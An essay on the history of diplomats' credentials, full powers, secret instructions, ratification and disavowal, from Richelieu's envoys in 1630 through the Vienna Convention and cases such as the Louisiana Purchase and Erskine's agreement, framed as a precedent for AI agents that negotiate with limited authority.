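# Diplomats' full powers and instructions as a precedent for AI agents that negotiate with limited authority

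## What an envoy carries: credentials, full powers and instructions

An envoy is someone a ruler, government or firm sends to negotiate or speak for it. The sender is the principal, and the other side in the negotiation, or its representative, is the counterpart. For most of the history of diplomacy, a question sent home took weeks or months to answer. A principal who wanted an agreement within a few months had to let the envoy settle many points alone, and needed protection in case the envoy settled them badly. Over the centuries, rulers and their lawyers developed documents and customs to meet both needs, and foreign ministries still use most of them.

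AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now raise the same difficulty when they bargain over prices and contract terms for people and firms. Two agents can trade a dozen offers in seconds, while the people they act for may need minutes or hours to read a message and reply. Counted in rounds of bargaining, a principal who takes an hour to reply is about as far away as a king whose letters travel by ship. An AI delegate is an AI agent that may negotiate or conclude agreements for a principal within stated limits. Does the history of envoys support giving AI delegates the broad authority that rulers once had to give envoys because letters were slow, and where does the comparison fail?

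### Buying a port

Suppose that a ruler wants a port that belongs to a neighbouring duke. She will pay up to 100 for it (the unit doesn't matter) and would rather pay less. A letter between the two courts takes three weeks each way. She sends an envoy with three papers:

- a letter to the duke, giving the envoy's name and rank and asking the duke to believe what the envoy tells him on her behalf;
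- a signed and sealed declaration that the envoy may negotiate and sign, in her name, a treaty for the purchase of the port;
- a private memorandum telling the envoy to open at 60, to offer the duke's merchants free use of the harbour before offering more money, to refuse any clause that lets the duke's warships stay, and never to go above 100.

The letter to the duke is the envoy's credentials, which establish who he is and the rank in which the duke should receive him. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel likened credentials to a general letter of attorney and called them the minister's open mandate. A mandate is everything a representative may do for a principal, including the limits on that authority.

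The sealed declaration, in which the ruler states which of the envoy's acts she will treat as her own, is called the full powers, and an envoy who holds full powers is a plenipotentiary. The modern version is short. In the United Nations' *Model Instrument of Full Powers*, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister authorizes a named envoy to perform a specific act, such as signing, for a named treaty, then adds the place, the date and a signature. The form has no blank for a price, an aim or a list of concessions. It does include one important choice, which is whether the envoy's signature of the treaty is "subject to ratification" or "without reservation as to ratification".

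Older full powers were worded more ceremoniously. Anthony Aust (2007), in *Full powers*, quotes a British text in which the monarch declares trust in the "Wisdom, Loyalty, Diligence and Circumspection" of Sir Patrick Dean, and calls the style "antiquated nonsense". Aust explains that full powers, whatever their wording, are only evidence that the named person may perform certain acts for a state in making a treaty.

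Despite their name, full powers are usually limited to a specific task, so an envoy with full powers to buy the port cannot sell a province. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), they usually cover one named treaty and one named person, who cannot pass them on to a successor in the same post. The UN advises governments to name two people in case one falls ill or misses the ceremony. Some countries have instead lodged general full powers with the UN Secretary-General, which let a particular representative sign any treaty in the Secretary-General's keeping.

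One document has sometimes served as both credentials and full powers. An envoy to a republic or a congress might carry no letter of credence, so his full powers had to prove both his identity and his authority. At a modern conference the two are legally distinct. Credentials admit a delegate to the meeting and allow them to sign its Final Act, the formal document that closes the conference, but the delegate needs full powers to sign the treaty itself.

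The private memorandum is called the instructions, and in it the ruler sets out what she wants, what she would give for it and the worst terms she would accept. The instructions are the most likely of the three papers to change, because nobody at home can foresee every proposal the duke might make. The ruler adds to them or changes them in later letters, partly in response to the envoy's reports, so the envoy has some influence over the limits they set. An envoy who describes the duke as desperate for money will probably receive different orders from one who describes him as proud and in no hurry.

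### What the duke may read

The duke also has to be careful, because the stranger in his hall could be an impostor, or a genuine courtier with no authority to buy anything. If he bargains with either, he reveals his own position and gets nothing that the ruler has to honour. So he asks to see the credentials and the full powers before he talks seriously. Aust calls the production of full powers a fundamental safeguard for the other side's representatives, and the United Nations says the requirement protects the other states that may join the treaty. Its treaty office checks the document before anyone signs. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need full powers because their office is enough to prove their authority.

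Envoys sometimes keep even their full powers secret for a while. During the American War of Independence, John Adams held a full power to negotiate a treaty of commerce with Britain. In a letter in the *Diary of John Adams, volume 4*, the French foreign minister, Vergennes, advised him to show it to nobody for the time being and to keep the English ministry from learning of it too early. The fact that Adams held this authority was itself informative. But full powers serve their purpose only when the counterpart reads them, so an envoy who means to use them can only delay showing them.

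Instructions are different, because showing them to the other side can weaken the ruler's bargaining position. Suppose the ruler would pay up to 100 for the port and the duke would sell for anything above 70. Any price between 70 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, and bargaining decides how they split the 30. At a price of 80, the ruler gains 20 and the duke gains 10. If the duke has read the instructions, he has little reason to accept 80, because he knows the ruler would pay 99 rather than go without the port. The ruler would gain in the same way from learning the duke's limit of 70.

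Governments have gone to great lengths to learn each other's negotiating instructions. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the main naval powers bargained over the relative size of their fleets. An American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley read Japan's instructions to its ambassadors. According to the US Army, this told the Americans the lowest naval ratio that Japan would accept. Nedved (2023) notes that this was lower than the ratio Japan's negotiators were asking for. The final ratio let Japan keep three tons of capital ships for every five kept by the United States or Britain.

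The evidence doesn't quite show that the codebreakers were responsible for the result. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the decrypted messages as "of mixed importance" and says some were timely. The American delegates might have held out for the same ratio without reading them. Still, a negotiator who knows the other side's limit can hold out with much less fear of wrecking the talks.

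Custom came to dictate that nobody could properly force an envoy to show his instructions, and that he could not show them without his principal's permission. Some courts exploited the counterpart's curiosity by drawing up two sets of instructions, one with the true limits and one meant to be seen. The ruler could give her envoy a second paper that sets the limit at 80, to show with apparent reluctance when the duke asks for 90. Other courts preferred to give the most delicate orders orally, since a ruler can deny a conversation more easily than a letter.

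### Why the envoy can sign what the ruler forbade

The full powers in the example cover a treaty to buy the port and mention no price. The instructions set a maximum of 100. An envoy who signs at 120 disobeys the ruler, but he acts within the authority she declared to the duke under her seal.

The ruler could close this gap only by writing "up to 100" into the full powers, which the duke reads. She can safely put some limits there. She can confine the envoy to this one port, or to a purchase for money with no promise of troops, because it does her no harm if the duke knows. A limit that loses its value once the counterpart learns of it has to go into the instructions, which bind the envoy but are not shown to the duke. So as long as the ruler wants to bargain over the price, her envoy will have the power to agree to more than the instructions permit, however carefully she drafts the documents.

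Vattel started from the ordinary law of agents. The envoy must not depart from his instructions, but every promise he makes within the terms of his commission and the extent of his powers binds the principal. Under that rule, the ruler bears the loss when the envoy uses the extra power. She owes the duke 120 and may punish the envoy. This makes some sense, because she picked the envoy and wrote the memorandum, whereas the duke checked the only paper he had any right to see. The rule also makes full powers risky to sign. Vattel wrote that if they had their full effect, princes could not be too cautious in granting them.

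### Keeping control from a distance

Principals have four main ways to keep or regain control over an envoy. They differ mostly in when the principal steps in and who suffers from the delay.

Referral home comes earliest. The envoy puts a question to the principal and waits for the answer before going on. If the duke refuses to go below 105, the envoy writes to the ruler and the talks stop for six weeks. She loses nothing by a wrong decision of the envoy's, because he hasn't made one. She may lose the port, though, if another buyer arrives in the fifth week. The pause also tells the duke something: 105 is probably close to a limit, or the envoy wouldn't need to ask. (An envoy who is merely playing for time can say that he has to write home as well, so the duke can't be sure.)

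An envoy who agrees to or signs something ad referendum does so provisionally, subject to his principal's confirmation. This lets him finish the bargaining before he refers anything home. Faced with the same demand for 105, he settles the whole text with the duke, signs it ad referendum and sends it to the ruler. She then has a complete bargain to accept or reject, rather than the single question he would otherwise have referred to her. Once she confirms it, the signature becomes what the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* calls "definitive". Signing ad referendum suits an envoy who has exceeded his instructions, or whose instructions don't cover the point, but who thinks his principal would want the deal.

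Ratification is the principal's later confirmation of what the envoy agreed, without which the agreement may not bind. If the ruler has reserved ratification, even a treaty at 90, which is clearly within the envoy's instructions, must go back to her before she owes the duke anything. The United Nations explains that states today also use the time between signing and ratification to seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Meanwhile, a state that has signed must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, so the duke could not pull down the harbour walls after signing.

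The United Nations Secretariat once reported that it treated a signature ad referendum like a signature subject to ratification, though it acknowledged that views on the point differed. It had always required full powers for a signature ad referendum too, so an envoy without authority to sign could not sign provisionally instead.

A ruler who can review the finished treaty before ratifying it has less need to limit her envoy's powers beforehand. Vattel reported that princes of his time customarily reserved ratification, and he reasoned that because the envoy's agreement stays invalid until the prince sanctions it, "there is less danger in vesting him with unlimited powers". This shifts some of the risk to the duke, who has named his price and perhaps turned away another buyer, and must now wait weeks to learn whether he has sold anything. If he reserves ratification too, both sides have to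 wait.

The last resort is disavowal, the principal's refusal to stand by what an envoy agreed. Suppose the envoy signs at 120 and the ruler rejects the agreement. If she reserved ratification, she can do this by declining to ratify. But Vattel thought that to refuse honourably she should have strong and substantial reasons, and in particular should be able to prove that her envoy departed from his instructions.

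That proof is awkward to give. The instructions are secret, and the ruler can't show the duke that she forbade 120 without revealing that she allowed 100, which gives away her bargaining position for the next round. The duke also can't tell whether she wrote the instructions before the envoy left or afterward. Her position is worse if the full powers she issued allowed signature without reservation as to ratification and the treaty itself required no ratification. The envoy's signature has then already bound her, and refusing to pay is a breach of the treaty. Either way, she will probably want to send another envoy, and the duke will remember the last one when he reads the new envoy's full powers.

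## How ratification became the act that binds, 1630 to 1969

In the summer of 1630 Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII of France, sent two envoys to the German city of Regensburg to negotiate with the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II. France and the emperor were on opposite sides of a war over Mantua and Montferrat, two duchies in northern Italy. After his troops captured Mantua in July, Ferdinand offered to recognise the French candidate, the Duke of Nevers, if France gave up the fortresses of Casale and Pinerolo and stopped backing his enemies, including the Swedes and the Dutch.

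The envoys asked for further instructions and got no answer. Louis was seriously ill, and Richelieu's rivals at court were trying to oust him. On 13 October one of the envoys, the friar Father Joseph, reluctantly signed the treaty. Louis recovered and refused to ratify it, and the French argued that the envoys had exceeded their authority. France benefited from the refusal. The Spanish abandoned their siege of Casale later that month, and in June 1631 the Treaty of Cherasco confirmed Nevers as duke and left both fortresses in French hands.

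The emperor's side had bargained with envoys who had the king's authority to negotiate, but it had no right to see their orders. Jurists gave opposite answers on whether a principal must honour an agreement that his envoy's full powers allowed but his secret instructions forbade. Over the next three centuries, governments dealt with the problem mostly by changing what a signature meant.

### Grotius protects the counterpart

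The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had published an answer five years before Regensburg, in *The Law of War and Peace* (1625). He held, in the chapter *On the Faith of Those Invested With Subordinate Powers in War*, that a sovereign must honour an agreement his representative made against secret instructions, as long as the representative stayed within his public commission.

Grotius saw two separate acts of will in the appointment of an agent. The principal promises everyone else that he will accept whatever the agent does in a certain kind of business. He also obliges the agent to follow directions that only the two of them know. An agent who ignores those directions wrongs the principal, but the principal is still bound by his promise to others.

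Grotius took Roman commercial law as his model. An owner who put a manager in charge of a business had to answer for the contracts the manager made in that business. He could protect himself by giving notice that nobody should deal with the manager, but if the notice never reached the customer, he still had to perform the contract. Grotius concluded that how far commanders can commit kings and nations depends on how well known their laws and customs are, because a limit protects the principal only if the other side had a chance to learn of it.

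According to Grotius, a representative who exceeds even his public commission must compensate the counterpart himself, with his property or, failing that, his liberty. Grotius also held that a principal who rejects an agreement commits an injustice if he keeps advantages he could not have had without it.

The Dutch Republic made a similar argument against Sweden in 1667, as the Dutch judge Van Bynkershoek recounts in *Quaestionum Juris Publici Libri Duo* (1737, translated 1930). The Swedish ambassador had obtained 140,000 imperials in compensation from the States-General, the assembly that conducted the republic's foreign affairs. In return, he declared all Sweden's claims satisfied and renounced certain places in Guinea and the right to sail there. Later that year, the Swedish king refused to acknowledge the agreement because the ambassador had not followed his secret instructions. The States-General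 replied that they had dealt with an envoy who held general powers, that they had no duty to find out his orders, and that the king could take action against him.

The States-General won under a clause of a new treaty with Sweden, signed that July, so the outcome doesn't show that Sweden or anyone else had accepted their view of the law.

### Bynkershoek protects the principal

Van Bynkershoek, president of the supreme court of Holland and Zeeland, thought the Swedish king had equity on his side. He started from the premise that a ruler owes only what he has agreed to, and reasoned that a ruler who forbade a term has not agreed to it.

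Although the ruler had agreed in the full powers to treat the envoy's acts as his own, Bynkershoek argued that such general words carried a tacit exception. Everyone knows that envoys also have private instructions, so in his view everyone should read the public document as subject to them. He even found support in the full powers' praise of the envoy as upright and trustworthy, since an envoy who broke his orders would not fit that description.

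Bynkershoek knew that under the ordinary law of agency, an exception to an agent's authority counts only if it is public, but he argued that ambassadors are different. By the custom of nations, he said, a ruler is bound only if the ambassador follows in good faith the instructions that the ruler has given "or will give later". His one concession was that if the full powers themselves set out the terms in detail, a ruler who secretly orders something else commits fraud and must stand by the public version.

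Taken alone, this argument would make general full powers almost worthless to the counterpart, since a ruler could write the missing instruction afterwards. Bynkershoek's other argument, from practice, is better. The Roman Senate had once told Scipio to make peace with Carthage on whatever terms he thought best, and nobody at Rome needed to confirm the result. By Bynkershoek's time, however, nearly all nations treated an envoy's agreement as invalid until the principals confirmed it. A counterpart who knows that the signature is provisional can't complain of being deceived. Bynkershoek thought nations were right to insist on ratification, since an envoy keeps his instructions in a strong box.

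He still didn't think a ruler could refuse to ratify on a whim. He thought an upright ruler had a duty to ratify if the envoy had kept to his instructions, and that refusing was a breach of faith. The ruler was free to refuse only if the envoy had exceeded his instructions or agreed to things they didn't cover.

Vattel, writing two decades later, kept Grotius's rule in principle but accepted the practice of ratification. He reasoned that only force of arms can compel a prince to perform a treaty, so nobody relies on the treaty until the prince has approved it himself. The counterpart therefore had to rely on the prince's honour.

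### From a near duty to a free choice

For most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, rulers behaved much as these writers said they should. The fullest evidence is in J. Mervyn Jones's *Full Powers and Ratification* (1946), which supplied many of the examples in a later Polish history, Szymański (2012), *Instytucja ratyfikacji umów międzynarodowych i konsekwencje zmiany jej charakteru prawnego*. At first, a ruler who ratified a treaty acknowledged his envoy's act and confirmed that the envoy had signed properly. The only generally accepted ground for refusing was that the envoy had exceeded his instructions, much the same ground that France had chosen in 1630.

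Rulers usually promised in the full powers themselves to ratify whatever their envoys agreed, as Queen Anne of Britain did for a treaty with the Dutch in 1703. In a treaty signed at Lisbon that year, the envoys added their own promise that their sovereigns would ratify. The dates suggest that nobody spent long on second thoughts. Spain and Portugal signed a treaty on their boundaries in Madrid on 13 January 1750. Spain ratified it two days later and Portugal on 26 January, so much of Portugal's delay may simply have been the journey to Lisbon and back. (Collections of old treaties probably contain more of the ones that rulers ratified than of the ones they dropped, so refusals may have been commoner than these examples imply.)

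The American and French Revolutions changed the reason for ratifying. For a time, the United States tried giving the whole treaty-making power to Congress, and France tried giving it to the National Convention, but both found this unworkable. The United States Constitution of 1787 left negotiation to the president but required the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Szymański explains that once an elected body had to deliberate on a treaty, nobody could still treat ratification as obligatory. If an envoy's signature had already obliged the United States to ratify, the senators would have had nothing left to decide.

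This also meant that refusing to ratify no longer implied that the envoy had disobeyed. A king who refused was expected to blame his envoy, but a senate can reject a treaty simply because the senators don't like it, even if the envoy negotiated it exactly as the president told him to. The other side has less cause for complaint than the emperor had in 1630, because a constitution is public. Anyone who negotiates with the United States can find out that the Senate has to consent, and on Grotius's reasoning a principal may rely on a limit that the other side can discover.

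Bynkershoek's view made little difference in his lifetime, but it gained ground as constitutional government spread. In 1928 a group of American states agreed in the Havana Convention on Treaties that treaties bind only after ratification, even if neither the full powers nor the treaty mentions it. Rosales Zamora and Sanchez Rengifo (2025), in *Los plenos poderes en el derecho de los tratados*, regard the rule as a statement of existing practice in the Americas. In 1936 the English lawyer J. L. Brierly wrote that a state has "no legal, nor even a moral, duty" to ratify what its plenipotentiaries have signed, although it should not refuse lightly.

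Szymański lists several reasons lawyers now give for ratification: it allows a calm second look at the text, a check on the envoys, parliamentary control of the government and a chance to inform the public. Only the check on the envoys addressed the old problem of distance.

Full powers lost much of their meaning as ratification became the binding act. In 1703 they contained a ruler's promise to confirm whatever the envoy settled. A government that is free to refuse ratification cannot seriously promise that, even if its officials still copy the old wording. For a treaty that needs ratification, the useful part of the document is the proof that the envoy may negotiate and sign.

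Ratification takes time, however, so governments also made agreements without it, by exchanging notes or between ministries. American presidents developed the executive agreement, which doesn't go through the Senate's treaty procedure. According to Szymański, ratification was never the only way states concluded treaties. Some agreements continued to bind on signature, and for those the dispute between Grotius and Bynkershoek still mattered.

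### China refuses the Treaty of Livadia

States were free to refuse ratification, but refusing could still harm them. Russia had occupied the Ili Valley in Xinjiang, in the far west of the Qing empire, since 1871 and had promised to return it. On 2 October 1879 the Chinese envoy Chonghou signed a treaty at Livadia, in Crimea, that returned only part of it. Russia was to keep the west of the valley and receive five million roubles, seven new consulates, and duty-free trade in Xinjiang and Mongolia.

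The terms shocked officials in Beijing, because a large Chinese army in the region far outnumbered the Russians. The court refused to ratify the treaty, stripped Chonghou of his rank, imprisoned him and sentenced him to death. Russia didn't want to give up what it had won, but it knew that the other great powers would not ignore an attempt to enforce an unratified treaty. It was also badly prepared for war, so it agreed to negotiate again if China pardoned Chonghou. Foreign diplomats and Queen Victoria pleaded for him, and in August 1880 the court announced that it would free him.

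Both countries had meanwhile prepared for war. A new envoy, Zeng Jize, signed the Treaty of Saint Petersburg in February 1881, almost seventeen months after Livadia. The new treaty returned nearly all the territory to China in exchange for a larger indemnity and left many of the other provisions unchanged.

The historian S. C. M. Paine doubts the official story that Chonghou was an inexperienced envoy who gave everything away because he was eager to get home. He had dealt with foreign powers for some thirty years, and Paine thinks he probably didn't make such concessions on his own. On Paine's account, the foreign ministry advised him badly and then let him take the blame. Neither government kept the records of the negotiations, so it is hard to be sure. If Paine is right, the case shows how easily a principal can blame its envoy when the counterpart has never seen the orders.

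China's refusal succeeded, much as France's had in 1630, because the other side was in no position to insist. A weaker state might have had the same legal right to refuse but been unable to use it.

### What the Vienna Convention settled

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969. Its text came from the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts treaties for the United Nations. Article 7 determines who may act for a state. *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention* (Hutchinson, 1996) repeats a remark from the drafting debates that Article 7 is the only article to connect treaties with the actions of human beings.

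Under Article 7, a person counts as representing a state if he produces appropriate full powers, or if practice or other circumstances show that the states concerned meant to do without them. The article also exempts heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. An ambassador needs no full powers to adopt the text of a treaty with the country where he is posted, and an accredited delegate needs none to adopt a text at the conference he attends. Adopting a text only fixes its wording. Both still need full powers to commit their states, unless the states concerned have agreed to dispense with them.

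In 1962 Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's proposals, wrote the article largely as advice to envoys about which papers to bring. He allowed a telegram to stand in for full powers until the document itself arrived. Hutchinson describes how Waldock rewrote the article for the second reading from the perspective of the officials negotiating with the envoy, who need to know when they can safely rely on him. The final text omitted the telegram clause.

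Under Article 8, if someone who does not count as a state's representative under Article 7 acts for it in concluding a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Suppose the envoy sent to buy the duke's port also signs a military alliance. Unless the ruler confirms the alliance, he owes the duke no soldiers, because the duke could read the envoy's full powers and they didn't mention an alliance.

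Under Article 12, a signature binds a state if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or if the state's intention to be bound by signature appears from its envoy's full powers or was expressed during the talks. A signature ad referendum counts as a full signature once the state confirms it. Article 14 likewise leaves the parties to choose whether a treaty needs ratification. Szymański reads Article 14 as ending the presumption that a treaty needs ratification when nobody has mentioned the subject. The Convention thus reversed the position the American states had taken at Havana.

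Two further articles limit a state's excuses after it has consented. Under Article 46, a state can't escape a treaty by citing a breach of its own rules on who may make treaties, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Hutchinson found that leading commentators disagreed about how Articles 7 and 46 apply together if a foreign minister, who needs no full powers, signs without the parliamentary approval that the constitution demands.

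Under Article 47, if a representative ignores a specific restriction on his authority to consent to a particular treaty, his state can't use this to invalidate its consent unless it notified the other negotiating states of the restriction before he consented. A secret instruction therefore can't invalidate consent, even if the other states know that envoys generally have instructions, so Bynkershoek's tacit exception fails. For treaties that bind on signature, the modern rule is close to the one Grotius took from the Roman law on shopkeepers.

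### A price limit under Article 47

Suppose that the ruler and the duke both accept the Convention and have agreed that their treaty will bind on signature. The ruler values the port at 100 and forbids her envoy to pay more. On Wednesday he signs at 120. What she owes depends on when the duke learned of the limit:

- If she put the limit only in the secret instructions, she owes 120.
- If she notified the duke on Monday that the envoy could not agree to more than 100, she can treat the consent as invalid and owes nothing.
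- If she notified him on Thursday, she owes 120, even if she can prove that she wrote the instructions months earlier.

Monday's notice protects the ruler if her envoy signs a bad deal, but it also shows the duke how much she is willing to pay. Suppose that if she keeps her limit secret, an obedient envoy would get the port for 85, leaving her 15 better off, and a disobedient one would sign at 120, leaving her 20 worse off. If she discloses the limit, the duke holds out for 99 and she gains 1. If *p* is the chance that the envoy disobeys, secrecy gains her 15(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 15 − 35*p*, on average, which is more than 1 when *p* is below 0.4. On these numbers, she should keep the limit secret unless she thinks the envoy is at least 40% likely to break it, in which case she would do better to send someone else.

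She could also notify the duke of a looser limit, such as 110, and keep the real one in the instructions. Her worst loss would then be 10 instead of 20, and the duke would not learn the exact figure. But he might refuse to sell for less than 105 because he believes she can pay it, and an obedient envoy would have to come home without the port.

Reserving ratification avoids this choice, because she can reject the treaty at 120 without having told the duke her limit beforehand. But even a sale at 85 is not final until the text reaches her and her answer returns, which takes six weeks.

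## What envoys did when letters took weeks or months, 1782 to 1848

Six weeks would have been quick for an American envoy in Europe to send a letter home and get a reply. On 29 January 1803 Robert Livingston, the United States minister in Paris, wrote to the secretary of state about a proposal he had made to the French. The letter arrived on 5 April, more than nine weeks later, so even an immediate answer could hardly have reached him before the middle of May.

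Envoys whose letters home took weeks or months sometimes agreed to things their instructions didn't allow. In *Rogue Diplomats* (2020), the American historian Seth Jacobs argues that American envoys repeatedly and knowingly disobeyed orders, that diplomats of other nations almost never did, and that the Americans were right "in nearly every instance". The table lists the best-known cases from before the telegraph, including two in which Britain and China disavowed their own envoys.

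| Talks and envoys | Time for news of the deal to reach the principal | Main limit on the envoy | What the envoy agreed | Principal's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1782: Franklin, Adams and Jay (US) | Over 14 weeks | Do nothing without France's knowledge | Preliminary peace with Britain, settled without France | Ratified |
| Paris, 1803: Livingston and Monroe (US) | 11 weeks | Land east of the Mississippi, for at most $9.2 million | All of Louisiana, for $15 million | Ratified |
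| Washington, 1809: Erskine (Britain) | About 5 weeks | Three conditions for lifting trade orders | An end to the orders, with one condition met | Disavowed |
| Ghent, 1814: five American envoys | Over 7 weeks | An end to impressment, until the government dropped the demand | Peace with no mention of impressment | Ratified |
| Chuenpi, 1841: Elliot (Britain) | About 11 weeks | Full compensation, and keep Chusan until China pays | Hong Kong and $6 million, with Chusan returned | Disavowed |
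| Chuenpi, 1841: Qishan (China) | 2 to 3 weeks | No authority to give up territory | The same terms as Elliot | Disavowed |
| Mexico, 1848: Trist (US) | 2½ weeks | Stop negotiating and come home | California and New Mexico, for $15 million | Ratified |

### Peace with Britain, 1782

The 1778 treaty of alliance between the United States and France forbade either country to make peace with Britain without the other's formal consent. In 1781 Congress went further and ordered its peace envoys to do nothing in the talks without France's knowledge and "ultimately to govern yourselves by their advice and opinion". The order appears in a 2021 roundtable on Jacobs's book in *Passport*, the review of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations.

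Benjamin Franklin was fond of the French, but John Adams and John Jay distrusted them, with some reason. The French foreign minister, Vergennes, wanted to keep the new country east of the Appalachians, according to Jacobs (2017), in *Going Rogue in the Age of Trump*. France had also promised Spain to go on fighting until Spain recovered Gibraltar, which was of no use to the Americans. On 30 November 1782 the American envoys signed preliminary articles with Britain without consulting Vergennes. Britain recognised American independence and gave up its claims as far west as the Mississippi.

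The text reached Congress in the middle of March 1783. Some members objected to the treatment of an ally, but Congress ratified the articles in April and punished nobody. Adams had written in March that he was "pretty well prepared" to be hanged or recalled.

Kathryn Statler, a reviewer in the SHAFR roundtable, thinks Jacobs exaggerates the offence against France. She argues that Vergennes opposed a separate peace but not separate talks, and that France was holding private talks of its own. The articles would also take effect only once Britain and France had made peace. She accepts that the envoys disobeyed Congress.

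Congress had told the American commissioners to consult Vergennes, but they chose not to because they thought his advice would serve France. Slow post did not keep them from asking him, since he worked at Versailles, a short carriage ride from Paris. Distance mattered only because it kept Congress from finding out in time to stop them.

### Livingston and Monroe buy Louisiana, 1803

The Louisiana envoys had a better excuse, since France offered them something nobody at home had expected. Secretary of State James Madison wrote their instructions on 2 March 1803 (*Letter from James Madison to Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*). He wanted New Orleans and the two Floridas, all east of the Mississippi, and his draft treaty expressly left France everything to the west.

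Madison knew he could not answer questions, so he tried to answer them in advance. He ranked the outcomes:

- If France would not sell all of the island of New Orleans, the envoys should take as much as they could get.
- If France would sell hardly any of it, they should ask for enough land on the river bank for a large commercial town.
- If France would give up no land at all, they should improve the existing right to store goods at New Orleans, adding the rights to own property, build hospitals and station consuls there.

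He also told them which terms they could give up. For example, they should press for a ten-year limit on France's trading privileges but could drop it if France insisted.

The draft offered 30 million livres, and the envoys could go up to 50 million "rather than lose the main object". At the exchange rate in the letter, $1.10 for six livres, these sums come to $5.5 million and about $9.2 million. (Lindsay Chervinsky, another SHAFR reviewer, gives the authorised sum as about $11.5 million, which is well above the ceiling in the letter.)

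To help the envoys price a partial sale, Madison valued the Floridas together at a quarter of New Orleans, and East Florida at half of West Florida. If the envoys applied those proportions to the ceiling of 50 million livres, they could pay 40 million for New Orleans alone, about 6.7 million for West Florida and about 3.3 million for East Florida. Madison still admitted that the instructions would "necessarily leave much to your discretion".

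James Monroe sailed to join Livingston on 8 March, according to Henry Adams's *History of the United States*. By the time he reached Paris in April, Napoleon had decided to sell the whole of Louisiana. On 29 April the envoys agreed to pay $15 million, of which about $3.75 million covered American citizens' claims against France, according to Infoplease's *Louisiana Purchase*. Madison's ceiling had included such claims, so the envoys exceeded it by more than 60 percent. The territory they bought was far larger, but it didn't include the Floridas.

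Their dispatches reached Madison on 14 July. If they had referred the offer home instead of accepting it, they would probably have waited until September for an answer. Britain and France went back to war in May, and nobody in Paris could be sure that Napoleon's offer would last the summer.

Madison, in *To Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe* (1803), sent the president's "entire approbation" on 29 July. He conceded that the western land was "not embraced by your powers" and explained that nobody had thought France would part with it. But he complained about the payment terms, because the envoys had not used $2 million in ready cash to lower the price or speed up delivery, as he had intended.

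The western land lay outside both the envoys' full powers and their instructions, so the treaty gave France no claim on the United States until the Americans ratified it. President Jefferson could have refused the purchase because the envoys had exceeded their authority, or because he doubted that the constitution allowed it. But he feared that Napoleon would change his mind, and the Senate gave its consent in October.

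Statler and Chervinsky say that Livingston and Monroe exceeded their instructions rather than disobeying them. Jacobs replies that this is a distinction without a difference, because the two envoys promised more money than they were allowed to spend for a province they had no orders to buy. But the difference matters a good deal to a principal. An envoy who meets an offer that his orders don't cover has to guess what the principal would want. Livingston and Monroe guessed correctly, whereas the envoys of 1782 didn't have to guess, because they already knew what Congress wanted them to do.

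### Erskine's agreement and the war of 1812

Six years later a British envoy guessed wrong. Britain was using trade orders, known as the Orders in Council, to restrict neutral ships' trade with Napoleon's Europe. The United States had banned trade with Britain and France in return. In January 1809 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, told his minister in Washington, David Erskine, that Britain would lift the orders for American ships on three conditions:

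- The United States must reopen trade with Britain but not with France.
- It must give up wartime trade with enemy colonies that those colonies didn't allow in peacetime.
- It must let the Royal Navy seize American ships that broke the American ban on trade with France.

The instructions took about ten weeks to arrive. Erskine found that the Americans would never formally agree to let a foreign navy enforce their laws. He concluded that Canning cared more about the result than the conditions. In April he promised that the orders would end on 10 June in return for renewed trade. Madison, now president, announced the agreement, and hundreds of American ships sailed.

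The news reached London in about five weeks. Canning disavowed the agreement at once and recalled Erskine, who didn't hold another diplomatic post until the 1820s. But the British government let ships that had sailed in reliance on Erskine's promise finish their voyages, which spared American merchants some of the loss. Madison restored the ban on British trade in August. Erskine's successor, Francis Jackson, then hinted that the Americans had known Erskine lacked authority, and Madison refused to deal with him any further.

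Canning had given Erskine permission to show the Americans his instructions in full. Erskine raised the conditions in the talks, but he dropped the ones the Americans rejected and never showed them the text, so they could not see that he had no authority to settle for less. If they had seen the instructions, they could have waited for London's confirmation before sending out their ships.

The Orders in Council were still in force three years later. On 16 June 1812 the British government told Parliament it would suspend them. Madison signed a declaration of war against Britain on 18 June, and on 23 June Britain formally withdrew the orders for American ships. Neither government could have known what the other was doing, and news of the repeal didn't reach Washington until August.

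The war might well not have happened if the post had been faster. The Senate had voted for it by only 19 to 13, so a change of three votes would have produced a tie. The American instructions for the later peace talks, printed in Madison, *Message from the President of the United States* (1814), name the orders and impressment as the main causes of the war. Impressment was the British navy's practice of taking sailors off American merchant ships and making them serve.

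Prompt news of the repeal might have kept the United States from declaring war, but the war did not stop when the news arrived. After hearing of the repeal, the British governor in Canada arranged a truce with the American general facing him, but Madison rejected the truce because Britain had conceded nothing on impressment.

Broader powers probably wouldn't have helped the British minister in Washington. He couldn't promise the repeal because he didn't know that his government had changed its mind. An envoy with wide authority can act on what he learns from his counterpart, but he still has to wait to hear what his principal has decided. After London disavowed Erskine, the Americans also had good reason to doubt any British promise that London had not confirmed.

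### Near and distant envoys at Ghent, 1814

The peace talks opened in August 1814 at Ghent, in present-day Belgium. The American envoys didn't insist on an end to impressment, although Madison had made that an indispensable condition, so Jacobs counts them among the diplomats who disobeyed their instructions.

The original instructions of April 1813 required the envoys to get Britain to give up impressment. But Napoleon had since fallen, so Britain had more troops to send across the Atlantic and less need to seize sailors. On 27 June 1814 Monroe, by then secretary of state, wrote that the envoys could leave impressment out of the treaty if they found this "indispensably necessary" to end the war. The letter took six weeks and reached Ghent on the evening of 8 August, after the first day's meeting. The envoys left impressment out of the treaty, as their latest instructions allowed.

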